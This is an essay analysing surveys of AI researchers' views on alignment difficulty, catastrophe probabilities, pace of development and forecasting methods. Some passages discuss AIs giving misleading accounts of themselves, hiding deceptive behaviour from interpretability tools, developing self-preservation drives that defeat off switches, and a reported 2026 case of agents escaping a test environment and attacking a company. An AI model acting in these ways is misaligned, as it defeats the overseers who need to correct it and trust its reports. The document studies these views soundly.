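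### What "harder than other problems" leaves open

The answer "harder" doesn't show how capable a respondent thinks a safe AI should be. One respondent might think that an AI must understand people better than today's models do before anyone can safely give it a goal, and so believe in a high capability floor. Another might think that today's models understand people well enough but that making them care is the hard part, and so want a capability ceiling until somebody finds a way to do that. A third might expect people to solve the problem after decades of work on small, harmless systems, without having a view on a floor or a ceiling.

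Greater capability makes misunderstandings rarer, but it also makes a machine better at avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Respondents have to combine both effects into a single rating of difficulty, so readers can't tell how much each one contributed.

"Other problems in AI" is a vague standard too. In 2023, respondents thought AI could probably build a payment website from scratch by 2028 but would need about 17 years before it could wire a new house. Alignment could be harder than building the website and easier than wiring the house. The standard also changes over time. If researchers make quick progress on everything except alignment, more of them can truthfully answer "harder" even though alignment is as hard as before. This may explain some of the rise since 2016.

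The answers are some evidence against the idea that alignment will be solved automatically as AI improves. GPT-4 had been public for about seven months by the 2023 round. If most respondents had believed that it largely solved the problem of getting a machine to understand what people mean, fewer would presumably have called Russell's problem harder than other problems in AI. But it isn't clear how long they had thought about Russell's problem. In Field's much smaller survey, most experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Russell's point about machines staying switched on. Many ESPAI respondents may have rated the argument within minutes of first reading it.

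### Important, but no more valuable to work on

The answers on value count against reading the majority for "very important" as support for alignment research. Many respondents who accept that the problem is important evidently don't think working on it now is a better use of time than working on something else.

*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the 2023 results, calls it "crazy" not to put the problem among the most important in the field. It quotes a reply that having "a reasonable attack" on a problem is what makes it important, a point the mathematician Richard Hamming made about science in general. By Hamming's standard, a researcher could accept all of Russell's argument and still rank the problem below one where progress is likely this year. Some respondents who gave a lower importance rating may have meant this, in which case they were already answering the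 question about value.

Supporters of alignment research can reply that the question is about the value of the work "today". The 2023 respondents expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines that outdo people at every task, by 2047. Someone who shares that expectation might want to wait until there are systems more like the dangerous ones to study, and someone who shares Carlsmith's hopes might leave most of the research to AI. Both would give today's work a modest rating while caring a great deal about the problem. Both would also be assuming that useful alignment research needs more capable AI than exists now. ESPAI respondents didn't give their reasons, so it is unknown how many think this.

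Respondents gave much firmer support to safety research in general. In 2016, 47% thought society should prioritise it more than it does. The figure was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, according to Portfolio. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, found 68%. A researcher can want more safety research without rating it higher than other work. For example, she might think that ten problems in AI, including alignment, each deserve a tenth of the field's effort, and that alignment gets a hundredth. She would then answer "as valuable" to Russell's question and "much more" to the question about priorities.

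Grace and colleagues defined safety research for their respondents as work aimed at reducing the risks of AI "beyond what is already accomplished" by making systems more capable. So the 70% want more of the safety that capability doesn't supply, which suggests that most of them don't expect capability alone to be enough. This is weak evidence, because the examples of safety research ranged from formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) to policy research, and half the sample also saw an example about reducing bias. A respondent worried about unfair hiring software would have answered the same way as one worried about Russell's machine. One view in the commentary is that more safety work would do harm if it failed to improve safety and mainly helped people lobby for bad policy.

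### Whether AI will explain itself

Carlsmith's plan and Shah's deferential assistant both need an AI that gives people honest, understandable accounts of what it is doing. ESPAI includes two questions about this.

In 2023, 912 respondents estimated how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Knowing the true reasons meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision was good. The median answer was "unlikely" (a chance between 10% and 40%), and only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not.

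About 650 respondents looked further ahead, to 2043. For each of eleven traits, they judged the chance that any of the leading AI systems of that year would have it. The median answer for "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions" was an even chance. The difference from the 2028 answer seems to reflect expected progress over fifteen years, but part of it may come from the wording, because the 2028 question was about typical systems, while a single trustworthy system would be enough for 2043. An even chance is rather low for such a weak condition.

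The same people were more confident about other traits. 81.4% thought it likely or very likely that in 2043 some systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, 82.3% that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. These researchers seem to expect articulate and inventive systems, but they don't seem to assume that such skill will make the systems' accounts of themselves trustworthy.

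This is the closest ESPAI comes to measuring what capability safe AI needs, but respondents were only predicting which traits AI will have. Someone who thinks trustworthy explanations are unlikely by 2043 might consider them essential, or might consider them unnecessary because other safeguards will do. An AI that doesn't explain itself accurately may be unable to examine its own workings, or it may be able to and mislead people anyway. More capability might fix the inability, but it would probably make misleading explanations harder to catch.

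Carlsmith's worry about meeting new designs and new powers at the same time also makes the speed of progress relevant. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within a given time after HLMI. The median answer was 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. Most respondents therefore expected developers to have years, and probably decades, between human-level AI and something far beyond it. Someone who expects that much time can reasonably worry less about where the ceiling is, because people would be more likely to notice trouble before AI got far past it.

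### The probability of catastrophe

ESPAI's best-known figures are its estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction or lasting disempowerment. The question had three versions, and the results below give medians first, with means in brackets.

| Version | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | pooled only |
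| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) | pooled only |

Portfolio gives pooled results for the three versions in the 2024 round, which AI Impacts ran that December and published in September 2026. The mean among 1,489 respondents was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

The median for the first version doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say 7%. If 49% of a group say 10% or more and nearly everyone else says 5% or less, the median is at most 5%, but it becomes 10% if another 2% of the group move up to 10%. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version, and in 2024 it was 51% overall. The mean for the first version rose by only about two percentage points.

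The 26% who gave at least a 25% chance can't be compared with the one in ten respondents who gave at least 25% to "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023, because the 2023 respondents were answering a different question, about the long-run effects of HLMI.

Retellings have also distorted the headline numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which argues that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view, describes headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI puts the median view at about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on building it. But respondents were estimating the combined chance of extinction and lasting disempowerment, so a future in which people survive without any say over it would count. The question also didn't assume that people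 would go on building AI, so a respondent who expects governments to halt development in time would give a low figure, however dangerous they think the technology is.

These figures can't be turned into a capability threshold, mainly because each one combines a respondent's views on how capable AI will become, what safeguards people will have by then, and how dangerous AI of that kind would be under those safeguards. Two respondents could both say 10% while disagreeing about all three.

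The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the 2022 median and mentions that another survey had found 2% with a similar question.

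If researchers estimated the risk at several levels of capability, one could plot risk against capability and find the highest level at which the risk is acceptable. ESPAI provides one point on that curve, for HLMI. Even spread over a century, the median estimate of 5% comes to about one in 2,000 a year, which is five times the level at which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable under British nuclear regulation. By that standard, the median researcher's estimate makes HLMI too risky. The respondents may not accept the standard, since 68.3% of them thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. They also had to guess what safeguards there would be, so their estimates could reflect how much confidence they had in those safeguards.

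Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, a much larger sample than ESPAI's. In reply to an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not". Portfolio points out that this doesn't refute ESPAI. People who give catastrophe a 10% chance can still worry more about things they consider nearly certain, and the UCL result doesn't show what probability researchers would give extinction. ESPAI found a similar pattern in 2024, when 83% thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

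### The survey behind the November 2026 headlines

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey was almost certainly conducted by the online publication Cybernews, whose survey matches the report's date, subject and main result.

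Cybernews surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, they had all published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, which could include unreviewed preprints. Of the respondents, 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America, and their fields included alignment, reasoning, planning and autonomous systems. The survey found that 39.2% wanted to slow frontier development, 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep its current pace.

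These percentages are consistent with 102 answers, 40 for slowing and 16 for a pause. "More than half" therefore means 56 people, and the share would have been exactly half if five of them had answered differently. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error would give a range of about 45% to 65%.

ESPAI respondents had been evenly divided on a similar question.

| Survey | Slower or paused | Current pace | Faster |
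|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 34.7% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 54.9% | 25.5% | not reported |

Opinion may have shifted. The share of ESPAI respondents choosing "much slower" had already risen from 5% to 9% in a year, and the Cybernews survey followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But the surveys also differ in whom they reached and what they asked. ESPAI respondents chose the pace that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with no option to pause, while Cybernews respondents said what ought to happen. Because of these differences and the later survey's small sample, the size of any shift is unknown.

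When asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose deliberate misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and only 20.4% chose misaligned AI. An AI's ability to perfectly understand and follow its user's intentions does not protect against a user who wants a biological weapon. A minimum standard for understanding human values would therefore do little to address the largest group's concern unless the AI also refused some requests, and a limit on dangerous skills would matter more.

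Respondents to one Cybernews question rated how plausible it is that an AI able to speed up its own development with little human involvement would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Because it names a specific capability, this question is closer to one about a capability ceiling than anything in ESPAI. According to Playtech, 30.4% found the risk very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. "Plausible" could mean a chance of 5% or of 60%, and the question doesn't mention safeguards.

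Respondents also disagreed about whether such systems exist. Of those surveyed, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself in this way, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. Some were therefore judging the danger of systems they thought already existed, and others of systems they didn't expect for years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same survey, notes a similar dispute over artificial general intelligence, which some respondents thought had already arrived while more than half thought it needed a technological breakthrough. A question about the capability at which AI becomes unsafe would have to define that capability by particular tasks. Otherwise, respondents who chose the same answer could have very different systems in mind.

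## Polls and interviews in the alignment community and beyond it

Some studies smaller than ESPAI let people give their reasons or tested their knowledge, and several compared people who work on alignment with other AI researchers. None asked directly what capability safe AI needs, but some of the reasons people gave come close to an answer.

### When an AI is too weak to do what people want

In May 2021, MIRI's Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and a grant-maker. Forty-four replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research. For comparison, he asked respondents to imagine a world that made an enormous effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working for the equivalent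 of 200 years before advanced AI arrived. He then asked how likely the same loss was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. On the second question, the mean was 80% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 28% among those who named another employer. The MIRI group is tiny, but unfamiliarity with the arguments is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since everyone Bensinger approached worked on the subject.

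Some of the variation arose because people interpreted the questions differently. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but added that on a narrow reading the answer would be about 15%. The higher figure included futures in which people never build very capable AI and so miss most of its potential benefits, as well as cases where systems fail to do what people want because they are too weak. So 35 percentage points of this answer depended on whether a lack of capability counts as a failure of alignment. On the broad reading, stopping short of advanced AI would lose most of the future's value, which is a reason to want more capability that is separate from making AI safe.

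Another respondent answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the question literally, because the people deploying an AI may want things that are bad for the world, and then it is better if the AI doesn't do them. A third asked whether "wanted" meant people's present values or the values they would hold after reflection. An AI would need to understand values much better to work out the second. A fourth thought that alignment might always reduce capability somewhat, in which case competition would push developers to do without alignment.

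These respondents noticed what the question left unspecified, and several said their numbers would change if they thought for longer. The 30% median combines answers to several different questions, so it is misleading to quote it as the field's estimate of the danger of misaligned AI.

### Why AI researchers reject the alignment argument

Most AI researchers don't work on alignment. Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. In each interview, Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In a typical example, a company's owners tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit but also to avoid exploiting people, and the owners can't express the second instruction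 mathematically.

Fifty-five people called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, 40 never did, and two gave no usable answer. Fifty-eight called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 gave both answers. A questionnaire would have recorded only one answer from each of them.

The common reasons for rejecting the argument amount to views about required capability. Some interviewees expected the normal course of AI development to solve the problem, which suggests they thought better systems would also be safer, although this category covered very mixed remarks. Some said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, which implies a lower minimum capability than the argument assumes. Others expected engineers to test systems before releasing them, or not to write such a careless objective in the first place. For this last group, the capability of the testers and designers matters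 most, and the question is how long they can keep up with the systems they are checking.

Acceptance varied with what people worked on. More than 60% of researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems are trained with rewards, accepted the argument at some point, compared with fewer than half in language processing and computer vision. Reinforcement-learning researchers may have seen more systems exploit a badly chosen reward. But small differences between fields mean little. Fewer than half of deep-learning researchers accepted the argument when the analysis classified people by their own descriptions of their work, but 65% did when it used their websites and publication profiles. One person also did most of the transcript coding and knew who had said what.

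Field turned objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into nine statements and asked 111 experts how much they agreed with each. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch a misbehaving AI off. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

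Someone who expects an off switch to always work has little reason to believe in a capability ceiling, because the switch would make an AI safe enough at any level of capability. A ceiling makes more sense to someone who expects the switch to become less reliable as the AI becomes more capable.

The table gives average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), in each professional group.

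| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

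AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers and academics differ little on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but they differ a lot on whether people can switch the AI off. If that pattern is real, the groups disagree less about what advanced AI will be like than about whether people will be able to stop it. The pattern may not be real, because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

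The two outlooks also overlap. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since one can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously, but people who hold both don't belong to either camp.

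### Safety experts on what an AI needs to understand

People inside the field disagree too. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The true counts may be higher, because McLean did not raise every topic with every person. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out the group that believes the takeover story most firmly.

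Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected it, made an argument like Barnett's. He observed that a user can ask a language model for a short program and usually get what they had in mind without listing every condition. Turner still considers an AI takeover possible, but thinks it would happen because someone asked for it.

Gillian Hadfield thinks an AI needs "normative competence" as well as an understanding of requests. This is the ability to work out a society's rules by observation and follow them. For example, signs telling people to wear masks stayed up long after the pandemic, but most people knew they no longer applied, except perhaps in a hospital. An AI that couldn't tell which signs still applied would be an unreliable member of society. Hadfield fears that if AIs like this spread through banking and the law, people would stop trusting those institutions, and that the damage would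 be very hard to repair.

This is one of the clearest arguments for a capability floor in these studies, and it concerns social rules more than any one person's wishes. Turner's evidence doesn't refute it, because the bakery assistant could understand its owner perfectly and still break a rule that every other baker in town observes. But Hadfield's floor isn't sufficient for safety, at least against the dangers MIRI worries about, because an AI that can read the rules may also learn which ones it can get away with breaking.

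### Training, values and obedience

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, or CaML, is a research group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In 2026 it ran two rounds of polls on disputed questions in alignment. Some of the poll statements bear on whether current training methods are good enough and whether an AI needs good values or only obedience.

In the first round of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) put statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in the alignment community discuss their work. One statement was that robust alignment requires "alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a huge amount of text. Developers currently do most of their work on the model's behaviour after this stage.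 One commenter leaned towards agreeing with the statement because there is good evidence that training data matters a lot for the character of current systems. The independent researcher Michael Dickens objected that no current approach will work and that the eventual solution will look like neither pretraining nor the work that now follows it.

Brazilek replied that "disagree" was meant to cover both Dickens's view and the view that the later stage is sufficient. People who think today's methods are nearly adequate and people who think they are hopeless could therefore both vote "disagree", and the number of such votes would not show which view is more common.

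Another statement was that partly aligned AIs, once they are powerful enough to transform society, "are likely to be stable under reflection". Tidmarsh explained that an AI sharing 70% of human values in 2030 would, if stable, have the same values in 3030. People who accept Dearnaley's related claim, that a nearly aligned AI will correct itself, would have to vote against this statement because they expect the AI's values to improve. People who expect the values to decay would also vote against it. One commenter did so, arguing that an AI working throughout the economy would keep meeting situations where principles give way to profit, and that reflection in advance wouldn't prepare it for them. Another thought that an AI is either inside a basin of attraction or outside it, so "partially aligned" means nothing here. A third was more hopeful, saying that work on corrigibility has produced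 a decent outline of how to keep such an AI stable, provided that companies use it.

Brazilek and colleagues also asked whether researchers underrate alignment to specific values relative to control. By specific values they meant any goal for an AI other than deferring to people. Dawn Drescher, who also served on the panel for the second round, considered control easier and safer, though less reliable, and valued it as a stopgap that might provide a few more years. She thought an incomplete attempt to give an AI good values could backfire. Another commenter called control a waste of time, arguing that people will eventually need an AI with the right values. Both could be right if Drescher is thinking of the next few years and the other commenter of the longer term.

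The second round, CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, included the statement that the risks of values alignment backfiring outweigh its expected benefits. The organisers noted that good values could make an AI easier to correct and limit the harm if people lost control of it, but might also make losing control more likely. One commenter argued that if loss of control is fairly likely anyway, good values are an invaluable safeguard. Another preferred an AI that cares only about people's current preferences, because an AI with a broader ideal of compassion might override them for people's own good, and a very advanced one could even alter people so that they approved.

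The second commenter's AI needs to know what people want now, and the first commenter's must also keep working properly when nobody can correct it. The vote doesn't reliably show how many people agree with each commenter, because some respondents took the statement to be about whether aligned AI would turn out better than unaligned AI.

CaML put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, who answered in private. It then put those statements and one more to the community, which cast 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. The scale ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The added statement, that compassion should be among the characteristics developers promote, received the strongest support, with 89% agreeing. This result doesn't settle the dispute over values and corrigibility, because voters could support compassion without giving up anything else.

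One of the clearer differences between the panel and the community was over whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from "mechanistic interpretability" tools, which examine a neural network's internal workings to determine what it is doing. In the community, 84% agreed that they will. The panel's average was only +0.4, with answers spread widely on both sides. One panellist thought it would happen only if developers trained a model hard against the tools or let it influence the training of its successor, and another expected an arms race. With 14 panellists and such varied answers, the average could easily have been a point and a half higher or lower, so it is better evidence that the panel was divided than that it mildly agreed.

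This matters for a capability ceiling because interpretability is one of the few ways to check an AI that always says the right thing. Someone who thinks deceptive AIs will defeat interpretability should want a lower ceiling. McLean's interviewees also disagreed about interpretability. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception altogether. Ajeya Cotra thought tests of a model's outward behaviour could provide up to 85% of what people need, and doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs in interpretability.

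In the polls, the panel and the community differed most on whether an extra dollar is better spent preventing "s-risks", futures with suffering on an enormous scale, than preventing human extinction and similar disasters. The panel leaned towards yes (+1.2) and the community towards no (−1.2). CaML acknowledges that its panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animals than alignment researchers generally are, so this gap may only reflect whom it invited.

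### Guessing what colleagues think

Bensinger ran his 2021 survey partly to check a prediction he had made in 2017 and had just repeated in an online argument. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a disaster in which the research community fails to solve a technical safety problem and the future permanently loses much of its value. His first survey question was reasonably close to this. Of the 19 respondents in the group he had described, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%, including 10 of the 15 who did technical research.

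If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 people would include 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time. The cut-off exaggerates the miss, though, because at least two of the eight people who didn't meet it answered exactly 10%, and counting them would raise the share to 68%. Bensinger suspects that opinion had shifted since 2017, but he accepts that the result casts some doubt on his original claim.

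One experienced insider overestimated how many colleagues were worried, but a well-informed forum reader who wrote down predictions before seeing the results underestimated how worried they were. On the first question, this reader expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6%, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. The reader also guessed 40% for MIRI staff, whose mean was 70%, and 7% for everyone else, whose mean was 19%.

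In a larger comparison, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for the company AE Studio (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). Respondents first said how much they agreed with a statement, and later how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed with it.

| Subject | What respondents thought | What they expected the community to think |
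|---|---|---|
| Promising research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theoretical work last | Much the same |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most expect it |
| Whether advancing capabilities and doing alignment research exclude each other | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not very hopeful |

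Respondents predicted the first row well, perhaps because anyone can see which research people publish, fund and advertise jobs for. Beliefs about the future are less visible, and in the other three rows respondents thought their colleagues were more pessimistic or more hostile to capability research than those colleagues actually were. The most alarmed people may write and speak the most, which would give a false impression of the average view.

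That kind of error can last. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that people in the field don't think for themselves enough, and one suspected that many defer to others without realising it. If researchers defer to what they wrongly believe is the majority opinion, each will hear others repeat it and take this as confirmation. An outsider who asks a few insiders what "the field" believes about safe levels of capability could then get a confident but wrong answer.

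The third row is closest to required capability. Berg and colleagues think respondents saw little conflict because capabilities are advancing so quickly that alignment work hardly adds to the pace. Respondents may instead have thought that better models make for better safety research. Hubinger made a similar point to McLean when he defended MIRI's early theoretical work as the best option at a time when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. But more than 60% of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so their answers don't amount to confidence in greater capability. They also rated plans to have AI solve alignment, like the one Carlsmith favours, below evaluations and interpretability. Corrigibility was in the theoretical group, which they rated lowest.

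The researchers may also have known their community better than the table suggests. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through posts on the forum LessWrong. If these respondents differed from the wider community, they could have predicted that community's views correctly and still not have matched the survey. A companion survey that AE Studio ran among effective altruists gives some reason to suspect this. It found that effective altruists consider AI risk less promising to work on than animal welfare, but a critic replying to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* pointed out that much larger surveys contradicted this finding.

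### Better informed, or already convinced

Safety researchers know the arguments about advanced AI better than other AI researchers do, and they worry about it more. Their opinion deserves extra weight if learning the arguments made them worry, but not if they were already worried.

Gates's interviews offer a partial test of whether selection explains the agreement, because many interviewees were meeting the argument for the first time. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the argument at some point, 30 had not heard of alignment before. Roughly half of the newcomers therefore accepted it, compared with a little over 60% of those who already knew of alignment. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a companion analysis, likewise reports a weak but fairly robust link between having heard of the subject and sympathy for the arguments. The argument can evidently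 persuade people who did not seek it out, so selection can't be the whole explanation. However, some of them may only have been polite to an interviewer who plainly took the subject seriously.

Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that they had done something new at work because of it. The lasting effect could have been a firmer objection or just more interest in the subject, rather than a change of mind. There was also no comparison group, and opinion about AI was changing anyway in 2022.

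Field also ran an experiment in which each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by more than chance could explain. Only 87 people remained at that stage, divided among the four texts, so the experiment would have missed a modest effect. The result does suggest that reading a few pages doesn't make sceptics worried, but the experiment didn't test the effect of months of study.

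Knowledge and concern are also less closely linked in Field's sample than they first appear. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that a misbehaving AI can always be switched off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence, which predicts drives such as self-preservation, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. While 21% said they knew that term well or fairly well, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI. Many experts had apparently arrived at the idea, or at least found it plausible when they read it, without knowing its name. Testing people's vocabulary therefore underestimates how many of them can follow the argument.

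Researchers' views also partly reflect their temperament. Berg and colleagues could predict alignment researchers' positions from the researchers' personality and moral attitudes better than chance. How highly someone valued individual liberty was the best single predictor of whether they supported a pause in AI development. Valuing liberty is a reasonable basis for a view about government policy, but it isn't knowledge of AI.

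Knowing the arguments doesn't produce agreement either. Bensinger's respondents knew them about as well as anyone in 2021, yet the MIRI staff among them gave a probability nearly three times as high as the others did. Nine of the 17 people McLean interviewed, all of them persuaded to some extent that AI could be an existential risk, thought the field relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. People who studied the same arguments and found them worthless would have had little reason to stay in the field, so they were probably not among those McLean, Bensinger or AE Studio asked.

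## How the wording of a question changes the answer

MIRI staff gave higher probabilities of disaster than their colleagues because they held different views. But two groups with the same views can also give very different answers if a survey words its question differently for each group. Differences caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content are called framing effects.

Researchers detect one by giving random groups different wordings and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would produce. For a difference between two averages, the usual yardstick for chance is the standard error:

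Standard error of the difference = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their answers spread. A gap of more than about twice the standard error would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. An experiment like this can show that answers depend on the wording, but not which wording produces more accurate answers.

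### Naming a year or naming a probability

In ESPAI's timing questions, half the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a number of years for each. The other half receive three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. Each respondent keeps the format they were given for the whole survey.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from the 2023 round. Among people who were given a probability and asked for a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people who were given a number of years and asked for a probability, the median answer for 20 years was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. Someone with a settled view would give the same forecast in either format, since both formats measure points on the same curve of probability over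 time.

The answers about retail salespeople were even harder to reconcile. One group gave the probability that machines could do the job better and more cheaply by 2073, and the median answer was 90%. The other group gave the year when that probability would reach 90%, and more than 85% of them named a year before 2073.

In their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues got later forecasts when they asked for the probability within given periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, than when they asked for the number of years until a given probability. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Respondents may take the periods as a hint about what range the researchers consider sensible, and spread the probability across it.

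Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, which depend on how AI Impacts asks for them. Respondents did expect HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022. Even those given the format that led to later dates put a 50% chance on HLMI within 34 years, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022.

### From three answers to one date

To combine the two formats, AI Impacts needs a whole curve for each respondent, but each one has supplied only three points. It fills the gaps with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times:

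f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

In this formula, t is the number of years from now. The shape k controls how the probability builds up at first, and the scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The area under the curve up to a given year is the probability that the milestone arrives by then. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

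Imagine two respondents, Ana and Ben, whose answers match the 2023 survey medians for when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Ana was given probabilities and asked for the number of years until each was reached, while Ben was given numbers of years and asked for the probability of HLMI within each. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years comes close to Ana's answers, and one with a shape of 1.2 and a scale of 45 years comes close to Ben's.

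| Years from now | Ana's answer | Ana's curve | Ben's answer | Ben's curve | Average of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | – | 6% | 8% |
| 10 | – | 24% | 10% | 13% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 27% | 38% |
| 40 | – | 81% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 50 | 90% | 88% | – | 59% | 74% |

AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The average of Ana's and Ben's curves reaches 50% after about 27 years, an answer neither of them gave. The headline date of 2047, which was 24 years away, comes from the same procedure with 1,714 respondents. It also falls between the dates that the two formats produced separately.

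Ana said 90% after 50 years, but her fitted curve gives 88%, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found much worse cases, including a respondent who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years but whose fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. He estimates that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the data. However, the combined forecast hardly changed when he replaced the gamma with curves that pass exactly through all three points.

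The method of averaging makes more difference. Many respondents were nearly certain that machines would be able to do every human job by 2100, and many others gave it almost no chance, so the average describes a moderate position that few people held. The respondents near zero also keep the average below 80% until 2843. Adamczewski prefers the median curve because it is convenient, but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

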